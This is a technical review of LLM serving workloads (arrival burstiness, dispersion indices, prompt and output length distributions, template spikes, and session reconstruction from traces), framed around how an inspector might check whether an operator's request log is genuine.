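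Burstiness also changed within one workload. Measured in five-minute windows, requests to the largest model were bursty throughout Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday and Friday. Requests to a role-playing model were never bursty during the day that Xiang and colleagues examined. They suggest that people type most role-play messages into chatbots, while programs send batches of requests to the general-purpose models.

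The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the steadiest arrivals. The CV of its IATs stayed near or below 1 for most of the day, and an exponential distribution fitted the IATs well. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to follow-up turns in conversations and partly to a larger share of clients that send requests steadily. Over a few minutes, a real workload of 14 million requests a week can therefore look much like the output of the simplest simulator.

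For BurstGPT, Wang and colleagues fitted a separate Gamma distribution to the gaps between requests in each 20-minute window. The shape α varied sharply in chat traffic during working hours, as did both α and β in API traffic. Some of the variation in chat may be estimation error. The chat service averaged 0.019 requests per second, or about 23 per window, although windows in working hours contain more. Estimates of α from 23 gaps in a perfect Poisson process would scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.26. API windows average about 250 requests, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.08, so the changes there are more convincing.

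Nixon and colleagues computed the CV of IATs minute by minute for each model on the Chutes platform. Most models had values above 1, including many with heavy traffic, so high volume alone did not smooth the arrivals. They also measured the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each IAT and the next. It was positive for many of the bursty models, so short gaps tended to follow short gaps and long gaps tended to follow long ones. Gaps drawn independently from a Gamma distribution can reproduce the high CV, but their autocorrelation is zero.

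*Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports abrupt changes in four traces from platforms that offer many models. Many models had between 40 and 100 idle intervals per hour and a CV of the request rate above 1. In one five-minute extract, two models received interleaved requests, then a burst went to just one of them. On average, 23–50% of the models were active at once. Because models burst at different times, an operator's total traffic should be smoother than a typical model's, so an inspector should compare it with other totals.

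Microsoft's traces contain sharp changes too. *NestedFP* (2025), a paper on switching a model's numerical precision to match demand, examined the Azure trace for 10 May 2024. In the most variable minute, one second had 31 requests and another had 98. A steady Poisson stream of about 60 requests per second would produce two such extreme seconds in the same minute only once every few years.

### Several requests in the same millisecond

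The Gamma model also fails at very short time scales. It never produces an inter-arrival time of exactly zero, so it can't place two requests at the same instant, yet FineServe often has several in one millisecond. When Zhang and colleagues counted requests per millisecond, they found a variance of 1.13 times the mean for the small dense models. For these models, they added a negative binomial distribution of counts to the Gamma model.

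A negative binomial count is a Poisson count whose mean varies from slot to slot according to a Gamma distribution. If the overall mean is m, the variance is m + m²/r, so the index of dispersion is 1 + m/r. A small r gives strong clumping, and a very large r gives an ordinary Poisson count.

The figure of 1.13 probably understates the clumping, because Zhang and colleagues almost certainly left out the milliseconds in which no requests arrived. That would explain why the small dense models had a mean count of 2.63 per millisecond, or 2,630 requests per second, when the whole platform averaged roughly 140 per second over the four months. It would also explain why no group has a mean below 1. If the small dense models received no more than the platform's average traffic, including the empty milliseconds would raise their index to at least 3.6. The index for the other groups would be between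 about 1.0 and 1.2. The paper's conclusion that only the small dense models need the extra distribution would still hold.

Simultaneous requests could come from programs that send many prompts in parallel, or from logging software that gives a whole batch one timestamp. An inspector should rule out the logging explanation before treating a lack of simultaneous requests in a suspect log as a warning sign.

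### Why one time scale is not enough

The negative binomial formula also applies to longer windows. Suppose that the underlying rate varies from window to window with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, and that arrivals are otherwise Poisson. In windows with a mean of m requests, random scatter contributes m to the variance and the changing rate contributes (0.2m)². The index of dispersion is then

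(m + 0.04m²) / m = 1 + 0.04m

It is 1.4 for windows with a mean of 10 requests and 401 for windows with a mean of 10,000. At ten requests per second, these windows last one second and about 17 minutes.

Suppose someone measures only the short windows of this stream and imitates it with independent Gamma gaps. For independent gaps, the index of dispersion approaches the square of their CV as the windows lengthen. A CV of about 1.18, or α of about 0.71, matches the measured index of 1.4 in short windows, but the index stays near 1.4 in long ones. In windows that average 10,000 requests, the standard deviation of the count is then about 118, compared with about 2,000 in the original stream. Nearly all of these windows would contain between 9,760 and 10,240 requests in the imitation, whereas counts in the original would commonly range from 6,000 to 14,000.

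The figure of 401 assumes that the rate stays high or low throughout the longer window. If the rate changes more often, high and low periods partly cancel. The last column of the table shows a stream whose rate takes a new, independent value about every 1,000 requests.

| Mean requests per window | Constant-rate Poisson | Independent Gamma gaps | 20% variation that lasts the whole window | 20% variation that lasts about 1,000 requests |
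|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 41 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 401 | 41 |

The window length at which the index stops growing indicates how long busy and quiet periods last. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes LLM traffic as sudden spikes followed by lulls, and attributes this pattern to how people use chatbots and similar applications.

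Statistics based on single gaps can miss such variation almost entirely. In the stream with an index of 401, the CV of IATs is only about 1.04 and the lag-1 autocorrelation about 0.04. It would take some 2,500 gaps to distinguish that autocorrelation from zero. But each gap has nearly the same weak correlation with the gap a thousand places later, and in long windows these correlations add up:

index of dispersion ≈ CV² × (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations at all lags)

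DeepSeek-R1's arrivals are therefore nearly Poisson only over short windows. Its request rate rose and fell over the day, so its index over several hours must be far above 1.

The index grows with the mean m even if the relative variation of the rate stays the same, so comparing two streams by their index requires a correction for volume. Subtracting 1 from the index and dividing by m gives the square of the relative variation, which is 0.04 in the example. Random sampling doesn't change this quantity. If a publisher keeps a random 1% of the requests, the index in the longest windows falls from 401 to 5 and the mean falls from 10,000 to 100, but (5 − 1)/100 is still 0.04. An inspector can therefore compare a complete log with a randomly sampled public trace, although the sample gives a noisier estimate.

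### Bursts at every scale

In some traffic the index of dispersion keeps growing over a very wide range of window lengths. Leland, Willinger, Taqqu and Wilson (1993) measured data packets on an Ethernet network and found that bursts had no natural length. According to *A practical guide to measuring the Hurst parameter*, each burst consisted of smaller bursts with calmer periods between them, at every scale from a few milliseconds to hours. Statisticians call such traffic self-similar. Most later studies of internet traffic found similar behavior.

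The Hurst parameter H describes how quickly the index grows with the window length T:

index of dispersion ∝ T^(2H − 1)

When H = 0.5, the index doesn't grow with window length, as in a Poisson process or a stream with independent gaps of finite variance. When H = 0.75, the index grows tenfold when the window becomes a hundred times as long.

*Wide-Area Traffic* (Paxson and Floyd, 1995) found that a Poisson process with a fixed rate for each hour fitted the times at which people started remote logins and file transfers. It did not fit many of the connections and packets that followed. Alibaba's traffic may be similarly divided between people who type role-play messages and programs that submit batches.

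Heavy-tailed session lengths, where a few sessions last far longer than the rest, are one known cause of self-similar traffic. *Reduced long-range dependence combining Poisson bursts with on–off sources* (2011) gives H = (3 − a)/2 for a model in which sessions start as a Poisson process and their lengths follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a between 1 and 2. An exponent of 1.5 therefore gives H = 0.75. Long agent tasks could make an LLM service's traffic self-similar in this way even if users start them independently.

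Shuffling the gaps between requests shows whether their order makes the index of dispersion grow. Shuffling keeps every gap, so the CV of IATs doesn't change, but the index stops growing if the order was responsible. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) uses a gap-shuffled stream as one of the comparisons in its study of data packets from a futures exchange. An analyst could do the same with an LLM trace and compare the index before and after.

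Packet bursts partly reflect how the server sends its answers, so results about packets do not apply directly to requests. In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with generative AI services and found packet bursts on several time scales within a session. The timing of the bursts was consistent across Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G, which indicates that the application produces them. To measure the burstiness of requests on an encrypted link, an inspector would first have to identify where each request begins.

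No published study appears to have estimated H for the arrival of LLM requests. The closest substitute is a plot in *DualScale* of how the variance of the request rate in Azure's seven-day trace changes with window length. The normalized variance is slightly higher in short windows than in long ones and peaks at 1.4. *DualScale* treats the peak as evidence of sharp swings within seconds, but Poisson scatter also grows as windows shrink. If the variance is normalized by the squared mean, a steady Poisson stream of 14 requests per second would have a value of about 0.7 in 0.1-second windows, half the peak. The higher variance in short windows is therefore good evidence of bursts only if the trace averaged well over 14 requests per second. The daytime rates in *NestedFP* suggest that it did, although quiet nights and weekends lower the average.

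Daily cycles complicate any estimate of H, because a regular rise and fall in the request rate also makes the index grow with window length. An analyst would have to remove the cycle first, then check that the index still grows across a wide range of window lengths. The Chutes trace would suit this test because it is complete and covers a year.

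## Prompt and output lengths

The amount of work each request brings to a server depends on the lengths of its prompt and output. Nixon and colleagues counted 35.8 trillion prompt tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens in the year-long Chutes trace, an average of about 5,850 prompt tokens and 412 output tokens for each of its 6.12 billion requests. Few requests were close to this average. Prompts ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, with some longer, and most outputs had between 10 and 1,000. Near the end of the year, the median output was below 100 tokens.

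Generators need a formula for prompt and output lengths, but published studies disagree about which one fits. The candidate formulas differ most in how often they produce very long prompts.

### The chance of a very long prompt

Let S(x) be the share of requests longer than x tokens, which is 1 minus the CDF. The tail of a distribution is the behavior of S(x) at large x. For an exponential distribution with mean m,

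S(x) = e^(−x/m)

so each additional m tokens divides the share by about 2.7. For a Pareto distribution with minimum x₀ and exponent a,

S(x) = (x₀/x)^a

so doubling the length always divides the share by 2^a, however long the prompts already are. A distribution with this property, at least at large lengths, is a power law. The Zipf distribution is a power law for whole numbers, in which the share of prompts with exactly k tokens is proportional to 1/k^s.

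In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ is the CDF of the standard bell curve, then

S(x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

A distribution has a heavy tail if its S(x) eventually exceeds that of every exponential distribution. The Pareto and log-normal both qualify. The table compares three distributions, each with a mean of 2,000 tokens.

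| Prompts per million longer than | Exponential | Log-normal (σ = 1.5) | Pareto (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 368,000 | 227,000 | 192,000 |
| 20,000 tokens | 45 | 11,200 | 6,090 |
| 200,000 tokens | 0 | 67 | 192 |

In the Pareto example, the 0.6% of prompts above 20,000 tokens hold 18% of all prompt tokens, compared with 0.05% for prompts of that length in the exponential example. Tokens are similarly concentrated in requests from real coding agents. Zhu and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of model calls had 10,000 or more prompt tokens that the server had not cached, but those calls supplied more than 70% of all uncached tokens.

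### Why a log-normal is not a power law

The Pareto is a power law and the log-normal is not, although Xiang and colleagues make the common mistake of calling both power laws. The log-normal has no fixed exponent, and its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. In the table, each tenfold increase in length divides the Pareto count by about 32, while the log-normal count is divided by 20 between 2,000 and 20,000 tokens and by almost 170 between 20,000 and 200,000.

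*Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) corrects the same mistake in a debate about city sizes. The proof uses the ratio f(tx)/f(x), where f is the density and t is above 1. This ratio is a fixed power of t for a Pareto distribution, but it shrinks to zero as x grows for a log-normal.

*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) points out that a log-normal can look like a power law over a limited range. The paper recommends plotting the data on two kinds of axes. With logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal bends downward. With a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis only, an exponential is straight and anything with a heavier tail curves upward. The analyst still needs enough long prompts to see the bend. A trace of 10,000 prompts would contain about two above 200,000 tokens under the Pareto in the table and probably one or none under the log-normal.

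### Three answers for prompts

BurstGPT (Wang et al.) concludes from a histogram that prompt lengths in chat traffic follow a Zipf distribution, with short prompts the most frequent. Xiang et al. found that a mixture of a Pareto and a log-normal best fit prompt lengths for Alibaba's general-purpose models. FineServe (Zhang et al.) reports a single smooth hump when lengths are plotted on a logarithmic scale, and models them with a log-normal.

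Some of this disagreement may come from the plots. On a logarithmic scale, the log-normal in the table above peaks at 649 tokens. On a linear scale with bars 200 tokens wide, the first bar is the tallest and the rest decline steadily, much as they would for a Zipf distribution. The BurstGPT histogram therefore doesn't rule out a log-normal.

The mixture should fit almost any data more closely than the other two distributions because it has five adjustable parameters, while the Zipf has one and the log-normal two. Zhang and colleagues compared the log-normal with the Zipf but not with the mixture. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) reports that least-squares fitting, a common method, can give badly wrong exponents, and that even a correct exponent is no evidence that the data follow a power law. It also notes that power laws often hold only above some minimum value. This is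 a reason to take the mixture seriously, since it allows an ordinary distribution for most prompts and a Pareto for the longest. Choosing among the three would require fitting them all to the same prompts and comparing them on prompts left out of the fit.

The three services and their customers also differ. Zhang and colleagues found far longer prompts than BurstGPT had, and concluded that long prompts have become more common. But the two datasets come from different services as well as different years, so the effect of time cannbe separated from the effect of the service. The hours covered also affect the fitted curve. In Alibaba's workload for long documents, the average prompt was 1.63 times as long in one part of the day as in another, and a curve fitted to the whole day blends the two.

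The choice between a log-normal and the mixture therefore depends partly on the method, but the tails in the newer data really do extend further. An inspector would learn little from knowing which curve fits best, and can avoid choosing one by comparing the suspect lengths directly with those of a similar service.

The choice of length distribution affects how much work a synthetic stream creates. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues released with BurstGPT draws prompt lengths from a Zipf distribution with parameter 1.1. If that is the exponent s, the share of prompts above a given length falls by only a fifth when the length grows tenfold, and the mean is infinite unless something caps the lengths. The cap then largely determines the amount of work.

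### Exponential outputs and what "memoryless" means

For outputs, Xiang and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fitted remarkably well in Alibaba's ordinary language workloads. The only obvious exception was the smallest general-purpose model. An exponential is memoryless, which means that

S(s + t) / S(s) = S(t)

for any lengths s and t. Suppose the mean output is 400 tokens. A response that has just begun has 400 tokens to go on average, and so does one that has already reached 1,000. This would happen if the model had the same small chance p of stopping after every token. *Threshold-Based Exclusive Batching for LLM Inference* (2026) uses that assumption as the baseline for its scheduling theory, where the mean output is 1/p. A mean of 400 tokens corresponds to a stopping chance of 0.25% per token.

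An exponential distribution of output lengths assumes that the chance of stopping is the same at every token, but a model's chance of stopping depends on what it has written so far. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a JSON record, where the model is very unlikely to stop before the closing bracket. The study generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat collection and tested which distributions could describe the lengths for a single prompt. The exponential passed a KS test for 10.7% of prompts and the log-normal for 60.3%. The log-t, a relative of the log-normal with a heavier tail, did best, passing for 93.1%.

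The paper attributes the heavy tails to stopping rates that vary between responses. Suppose half of all responses have a stopping rate that gives a mean length of 100 tokens, and the other half have a lower rate that gives a mean of 1,000. A new response averages 550 tokens. Of the responses still running after 500 tokens, nearly 99% have the lower rate, so the average remaining length has risen to about 990 tokens. If very low stopping rates are common enough, the tail becomes a power law. Specifically, if the density of stopping rates p behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, then S(n), the fraction of responses longer than n tokens, falls as 1/n^α.

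*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation. It generated 16 responses per prompt with two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on mathematics, coding, long-text and chat prompts. The typical distance of a response from its prompt's median length was between 11.5% and 18.2% of that median, compared with 100% for an exponential distribution. In six example prompts, the longest response was two to four times the median, which Wang, Qian and colleagues take as a sign of heavy tails. This is weak evidence, because 16 draws from an exponential distribution would typically include one longer than four times the median.

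The two studies used different prompts and models, which may explain why their results differ on the spread. But in both, output length for the typical single prompt is not memoryless. Alibaba's exponential distribution must therefore come from combining many kinds of prompt, and a scheduler with access to the prompt should be able to predict the remaining length better than that distribution implies.

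The combined distribution is not exponential everywhere, either. Wang and colleagues saw two peaks in the lengths of ChatGPT's responses in BurstGPT. Zhang and colleagues modeled outputs in FineServe with a log-normal and found heavier tails for large mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. Coding agents' output lengths depart furthest from an exponential. Zhu and colleagues published percentiles of output length per model call, which allow a rough test. If 50% of outputs are longer than 252 tokens and 10% are longer than 1,671, we can calculate the constant stopping rate that would produce that decline, and from it the average number of tokens still to come. If the distribution were exponential, this average would be the same in every row.

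| Part of the distribution | Implied tokens still to come, Claude Code | Implied tokens still to come, Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile to median | 300 | 280 |
| Median to 90th percentile | 880 | 470 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 2,130 | 1,120 |

Most agent outputs are short, with a median of 214 tokens, because the agent stops writing each time it calls a tool. But an output that has already run long is likely to run much longer. A generator that draws output lengths from an exponential distribution with the right mean would produce too few very short outputs and too few very long ones.

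### Reasoning and answers

A reasoning model usually outputs reasoning tokens and then the answer. In Alibaba's DeepSeek-R1 traffic, Xiang and colleagues found that the reasoning was on average up to four times as long as the answer. Total outputs were longer and varied more in length than those of ordinary models. The exponential curve fit the answer lengths better than the reasoning lengths.

The lengths of the two parts also rose and fell together more clearly than prompt and output lengths did. The ratio between them had two peaks, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to two kinds of task. In one, the model reasons its way to a complete answer, and in the other, to a concise one. They saw the same two peaks within the traffic of individual large clients, so the pattern doesn't come merely from combining different clients.

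A generator that draws reasoning and answer lengths separately would miss this, even if it matched the average ratio between them. For example, if both lengths were exponential and the mean reasoning length were four times the mean answer length, the share of reasoning in the output would have a single peak, close to 100%.

The factor of four does not hold for all reasoning models either. In the Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, 36.8 million of 90.1 million output tokens (41%) were reasoning, so the reasoning was shorter than the rest of the output. An inspector should compare a reasoning service with a reference trace from the same kind of use.

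### How outputs vary with prompts

Two streams can have the same distributions of prompt and output lengths but differ in which prompt lengths go with which output lengths. Randomly reassigning the outputs in a real log would leave both distributions unchanged but remove any relationship between the two lengths. Published studies disagree about how strong that relationship is.

In BurstGPT, Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's response length increases linearly with prompt length. Xiang and colleagues grouped Alibaba's requests by prompt length and compared the output lengths of each group. They found only a rough positive correlation, weaker than BurstGPT's, and suspect that templates and fixed output formats obscure it.

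Zhang and colleagues found that the relationship between prompt length and output length depends on the type of model. For small dense models, the median output rises with prompt length, peaks at prompts of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, and then falls by more than 60%. Their fitted curve for these models peaks at 620 output tokens and settles at 165 for prompts above 5,000. For large mixture-of-experts models, the median rises from about 100 tokens at a prompt length of 500 to 290 at 5,000, and levels off at 400 beyond 8,000. Linear interpolation between these values puts the crossing of the two curves at a prompt length of about 4,300 tokens.

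Zhang and colleagues suggest that users often send very long prompts to get a summary and medium-length ones to get an explanation. They also suggest that dense models compress long inputs because of their architecture. The evidence for the architectural explanation is weak, since customers chose the models themselves and may have chosen different ones for different tasks. The breakdown by task fits that alternative. For programming requests, the median output peaks at 950 tokens and falls to 520 as prompts get longer, whereas for social conversation it stays near 140 at all prompt lengths. Sending the same prompts to both types of model would separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture.

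These findings are compatible with Alibaba's weak correlation. If outputs get longer with prompt length in one part of the traffic, get shorter in another and stay flat in a third, the overall correlation can be almost zero even when the relationship is strong within some parts. A correlation coefficient would also miss much of a rise followed by a fall. Comparing median output length across ranges of prompt length, separately for each model, reveals more.

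### Spikes from templates

Many applications put a fixed block of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Others fill in a template in which only a few words change. These requests are all nearly the same length, so they form a narrow spike in the distribution of prompt lengths. If the user's text varies in length, the system prompt instead creates a sharp lower edge, because no request from that application can be shorter than its instructions.

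Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 FineServe requests by task. Prompts about law, science, finance, health and social matters had needle-like spikes at stable lengths, above a low and smooth background. Writing, entertainment and role-playing had broad plateaus, and programming and commerce had a hump with a smooth tail. For the spiky tasks, they used the model

P(X) = ρ₁δ(X − τ₁) + ρ₂δ(X − τ₂) + … + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂ − …) q(X)

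where each δ puts a share ρ of all prompts at exactly one length τ, and q is the smooth background. Xiang and colleagues ran into the same problem at Alibaba, where their mixture fitted task-specific workloads less well than general ones. Agents have templates too. According to *SMetric*, requests that open a session in the same agent framework share one prompt template.

To see why a smooth curve fails, suppose that 3% of a million prompts have exactly 1,200 tokens and the rest follow the log-normal from the earlier table. The log then contains about 30,200 prompts of that length, roughly 150 times the 200 or so that the log-normal alone would predict. But the KS distance between the log and the log-normal is only 0.02, well within the differences that can occur between neighboring periods of genuine traffic. A histogram with 100-token bars also hides most of the spike, because the bar containing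 it is only about 2.4 times as tall as predicted. An analyst looking for templates should therefore count exact lengths before grouping or smoothing them.

Images, audio and video produce spikes because applications tend to send files of standard sizes. Xiang and colleagues found that video inputs clustered around 2,500 tokens, and that one large client sent only images of about 1,200 tokens each for an entire day.

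Output lengths also have spikes. Codex often produces outputs of about 40 tokens, which Zhu and colleagues trace to a tool call that waits for an earlier command or interrupts it. Length limits cause other spikes. If output lengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of 412 tokens and the limit were 1,024, about 8% of outputs would be cut off at exactly 1,024 tokens.

A log without any spikes is therefore suspicious if the operator says it comes from business applications. It is much less suspicious for a story-writing or role-play service, where Zhang and colleagues found broad, smooth distributions.

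### The model determines the output length

Prompt lengths depend on users and their software, but output lengths also depend on which model answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2-13b-chat 10,000 prompts from public conversations, cut to match the prompt lengths in BurstGPT. ChatGPT's responses in BurstGPT grew longer as prompt length increased, while Llama's became shorter. The two sets of prompts matched only in length, so differences in content may explain part of the result. To account for the model's effect, their benchmark draws only the prompt lengths from a formula and lets the model under test determine the outputs.

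The effect carries over to later requests in a conversation because each answer becomes part of the next prompt. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes software that replays recorded agent sessions and inserts the responses of the model under test into later requests, so replaying one recording on two models produces two different streams.

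A forger who only writes numbers into a log can pair any prompt length with any output length. But if the declared model actually runs, output length depends on the content of the prompt, so a prompt of the right length with meaningless or unsuitable text may get an answer of an unrealistic length. To produce a realistic joint distribution of the two lengths on working chips, the forger would need text that resembles real requests in content as well as length.

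An inspector with access to the text could check whether the logged prompts and outputs belong together by running a sample of the prompts several times on the declared model with the same settings. If the log is real, its output lengths should fall within the range of the repeated runs about as often as new runs would. If output lengths vary as little as Wang, Qian and colleagues measured, a few dozen prompts might be enough to expose outputs that came from a different model or from no model. Heavy-tailed variation would require more prompts and more runs of each.

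## Sessions: how one request leads to the next

Prompt lengths depend on earlier requests, because each new prompt in a session contains the history so far. Prompts therefore tend to grow from turn to turn, and a follow-up can't arrive until the previous answer is complete. Both patterns are visible even in a log that omits the text of prompts and answers.

### Why later prompts contain earlier ones

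Coding agents mostly call models through two interfaces, Anthropic's Messages API and OpenAI's Chat Completions API. According to *SMetric*, both are stateless, so every request carries the full history and no session identifier. Providers also offer versions that store the history on the server, but these are optional and don't work for customers with a zero-data-retention policy.

Suppose a chatbot puts 500 tokens of instructions before the user's first message. The user then sends three messages of 100, 50 and 150 tokens.

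| Turn | New message | Full prompt | Answer | Repeated from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 + 100 = 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 600 + 300 + 50 = 950 | 400 | 900 (95%) |
| 3 | 150 | 950 + 400 + 150 = 1,500 | 200 | 1,350 (90%) |

The three prompts total 3,050 tokens, but only 800 are new, so prefix reuse could reach 74%. The server achieves this only if it keeps the results it computed while generating the answers as well as those for the prompts. Zhu and colleagues infer from token counts that GPT-5.4 mostly did so, whereas Claude models and GPT-5.5 mostly reprocessed the previous answer. Reprocessing would reduce reuse in the example's second and third turns to 63%.

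Reuse rises quickly with the number of turns. If each of T turns adds the same number of tokens, the repeated share of all prompt tokens in the session is

1 − 2/(T + 1)

which is 50% for three turns, 82% for ten and 98% for a hundred. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, describe a real coding session in which the model read 166,721 tokens at step 261 in order to write 151.

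### Rebuilding sessions from lengths

The rule that Nixon and colleagues used to rebuild sessions in the Chutes trace relies on each prompt containing the earlier ones. Request A can be the turn before request B only if

prompt(A) + output(A) < prompt(B)

If several of the user's ten most recent requests qualify and have no follow-up yet, the rule picks the one that leaves the fewest unexplained tokens in B. In the example, turn 2 leaves 1,500 − (950 + 400) = 150 tokens of turn 3 unexplained, which are the user's new message.

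The rule can link unrelated requests. Suppose the same user had also sent a separate 900-token prompt shortly before turn 2 and received a 30-token answer. That request would leave only 20 tokens of turn 2 unexplained, compared with 50 for the true previous turn, so the rule would link turn 2 to the wrong request. Bulk jobs are a bigger problem. If a program sends unrelated documents of random length and gets very short answers, half of its prompts are longer than the one before, so comparing each request with only the previous one would link half of them. Comparing each with the previous ten would link more. A batch of independent documents could therefore look like a series of conversations.

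The end times in the Chutes trace could remove many of these false links, because a real follow-up can't arrive before the previous answer is finished. Nixon and colleagues do not list this among their conditions. The limit of ten requests can also exclude the true previous turn when a client sends many requests in parallel, since ten others may arrive before the first answer is complete.

Other errors split real sessions. When a history nears the model's length limit, a coding agent usually has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The next prompt is much shorter than the last, so it looks like the start of a new session. Zhu and colleagues found compactions in 9.7% of their sessions. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions in one day's 35,037 coding sessions, and 99% of these compactions cut the history by more than 70%. Smaller cuts are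 common in some software. In OpenAI's Codex, 31% of the turns that a person started had a shorter prompt than the turn before, compared with 1.7% in Claude Code.

Reasoning models probably break the rule more often, because their output counts can include reasoning tokens that never appear in the next prompt. *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* (2026) reports that only 2.2% of reasoning tokens were reused, compared with 92.3% of system-prompt tokens. If the first answer in the example had come with 1,200 reasoning tokens, prompt and output would have totaled 2,100 tokens. The rule would then reject turn 1 as the predecessor of turn 2, whose prompt has only 950 tokens.

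Hashed content allows a stricter rule. *SMetric* links two requests from the same user if the later one has a turn number one higher and its sequence of hashed blocks begins with the earlier request's sequence. Accidental matches should be rare under this rule, though compaction still breaks the chain. Session statistics based only on lengths could be wrong in either direction, and the Chutes study doesn't report how often its rule was right.

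### How people chat

Most chatbot conversations are short. In the BurstGPT chat data, Wang and colleagues found that over 35% of conversations had only one request. The median was two, and 75% had four or fewer. They describe the number of conversations as falling exponentially with length, which would mean the same chance of stopping after every turn. Their figures suggest, though, that people are a little more likely to continue after a second request. At most 65% of conversations reached a second request, but those that did continued with a probability of about 73% at each of the next three steps.

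Xiang and colleagues examined 12 hours of Alibaba's DeepSeek-R1 traffic. They identified 188,986 of the 1,964,415 requests as parts of 57,205 multi-turn conversations. The paper gives a mean of 3.5 turns per conversation, but these counts give 3.3, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Neither figure is comparable with BurstGPT's median, because that median includes conversations of one request. If each remaining Alibaba request were its own conversation, the mean would be 1.07, and only 3% of conversations would have a second turn.

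That 3% is probably too low. Xiang and colleagues warn that parts of a conversation could fall outside the 12 hours and that the log store could have altered messages, both of which would hide links between turns. But the difference from BurstGPT is too large to be explained by a few cut-off conversations. The two services also had different users. BurstGPT's figures come from chat alone, while Alibaba's cloud also serves programs.

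The inter-turn times in the DeepSeek-R1 data concentrate around 100 seconds and have a very long tail. The published plot stops at the 75th percentile, so it omits the longest quarter of them. An inter-turn time runs from one request's arrival to the next, so it includes the time the model took to answer as well as the time the user spent reading and typing.

Some genuine streams have almost no sessions. In Alibaba's business API trace, Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of requests were multi-turn. A lack of conversations is therefore a sign of forgery only if the operator says the traffic comes from chat or agents.

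### How coding agents work through a task

A coding agent adds the result of each command to the history before it sends the next request, so one instruction from a developer can start a long chain of turns. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users, found orders of magnitude more turns per session than in other workloads.

Zhu and colleagues measured how long each part of this cycle took in the TraceLab sessions.

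| Between one turn and the next | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its output | 5.7 s | 22.2 s |
| A tool runs | 0.3 s | 13.6 s |
| A person reads, thinks and types | 1.4 min | 20.6 min |

Tool results triggered about 89% of the turns, so most gaps lasted seconds. But people's pauses took up 92% of total session time, largely because some developers left sessions open for hours or days. Chang and colleagues saw the same mixture in their one-day production trace, where the median coding session was active for only 20% of its lifetime and most of its idle periods lasted one to ten minutes.

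*When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) studied a week of traffic from FreeInference, a public service used mostly by agents. The median gap within a session was 8.2 seconds, and 99.7% of gaps were under 22 minutes. The median multi-turn session lasted 55 seconds, but 1% lasted about four hours or more, and the longest had 412 requests. *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* found that a log-normal distribution approximates inter-turn times for both chat and agents, though on different time scales. A log-normal that matches FreeInference's median gap and its share of gaps under 22 minutes has a mean of about 45 seconds, more than five times the median, so a few long pauses contribute much of the total waiting time.

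The largest agent traces come from *SMetric*, which covers two Alibaba clusters that served a commercial coding product from 10:00 to 12:00 on 29 May 2026. In both, more than 80% of prompt tokens repeated earlier ones, compared with 54–62% in chat traffic. About two-thirds of the reuse came from earlier turns of the same session. Another 18–20% came from system prompts shared by many sessions, and much of the rest from agents that start sub-agents with a copy of their own history. About 90% of reuse happened within roughly 100 seconds of the earlier request finishing. This is a different measure from the 100-second inter-turn time for DeepSeek-R1.

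The paper also gives a mean of only 2.3 turns per session, which seems too few for so much reuse. By the formula above, a session needs about nine equal turns to reach 80%. Uneven session sizes probably explain the gap, since the top quarter used more than 80% of the tokens. As an extreme example, suppose 95 of 100 sessions have one turn and the other five have 27 each. The mean is still 2.3 turns, but if every turn adds the same number of tokens, 88% of all prompt tokens are repeats and the five long sessions account for 95% of the total. The two-hour window also lowers the mean by cutting off sessions that began earlier or ended later. An inspector who compared only the average number of turns would miss the long sessions that use most of the tokens.

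### What prefix reuse reveals

Nixon and colleagues found that the cached share of a prompt on Chutes has two peaks, one near zero and one near 100%, with few requests in between. They attribute the low peak to new sessions, which have no history to reuse, and the high peak to follow-ups, which add a little to a long history. The TraceLab sessions fit this explanation, because a typical agent turn there reused 99% of its prompt, with about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones.

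The peaks differ between models. The two DeepSeek models that Nixon and colleagues plotted had many requests with no reuse, while MiniMax-M2.5, which coding agents use heavily, had a broader spread with many intermediate and high values. A generator that gave every request the average reuse would produce a single peak where real traffic has few requests.

Reuse also depends on the pause before a request, because servers delete cached results to free memory. Zhu and colleagues found that requests with low reuse began to appear after gaps of about five minutes, and that after an hour almost no requests could reuse their cached history. In the service that Chang and colleagues studied, cached results expired after five minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost theirs at least once. The number of cached tokens in a genuine log should therefore fall after long gaps, though how long depends on the operator's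 settings. If a log shows full reuse after an overnight pause, the operator should be able to explain where the server stored the results.

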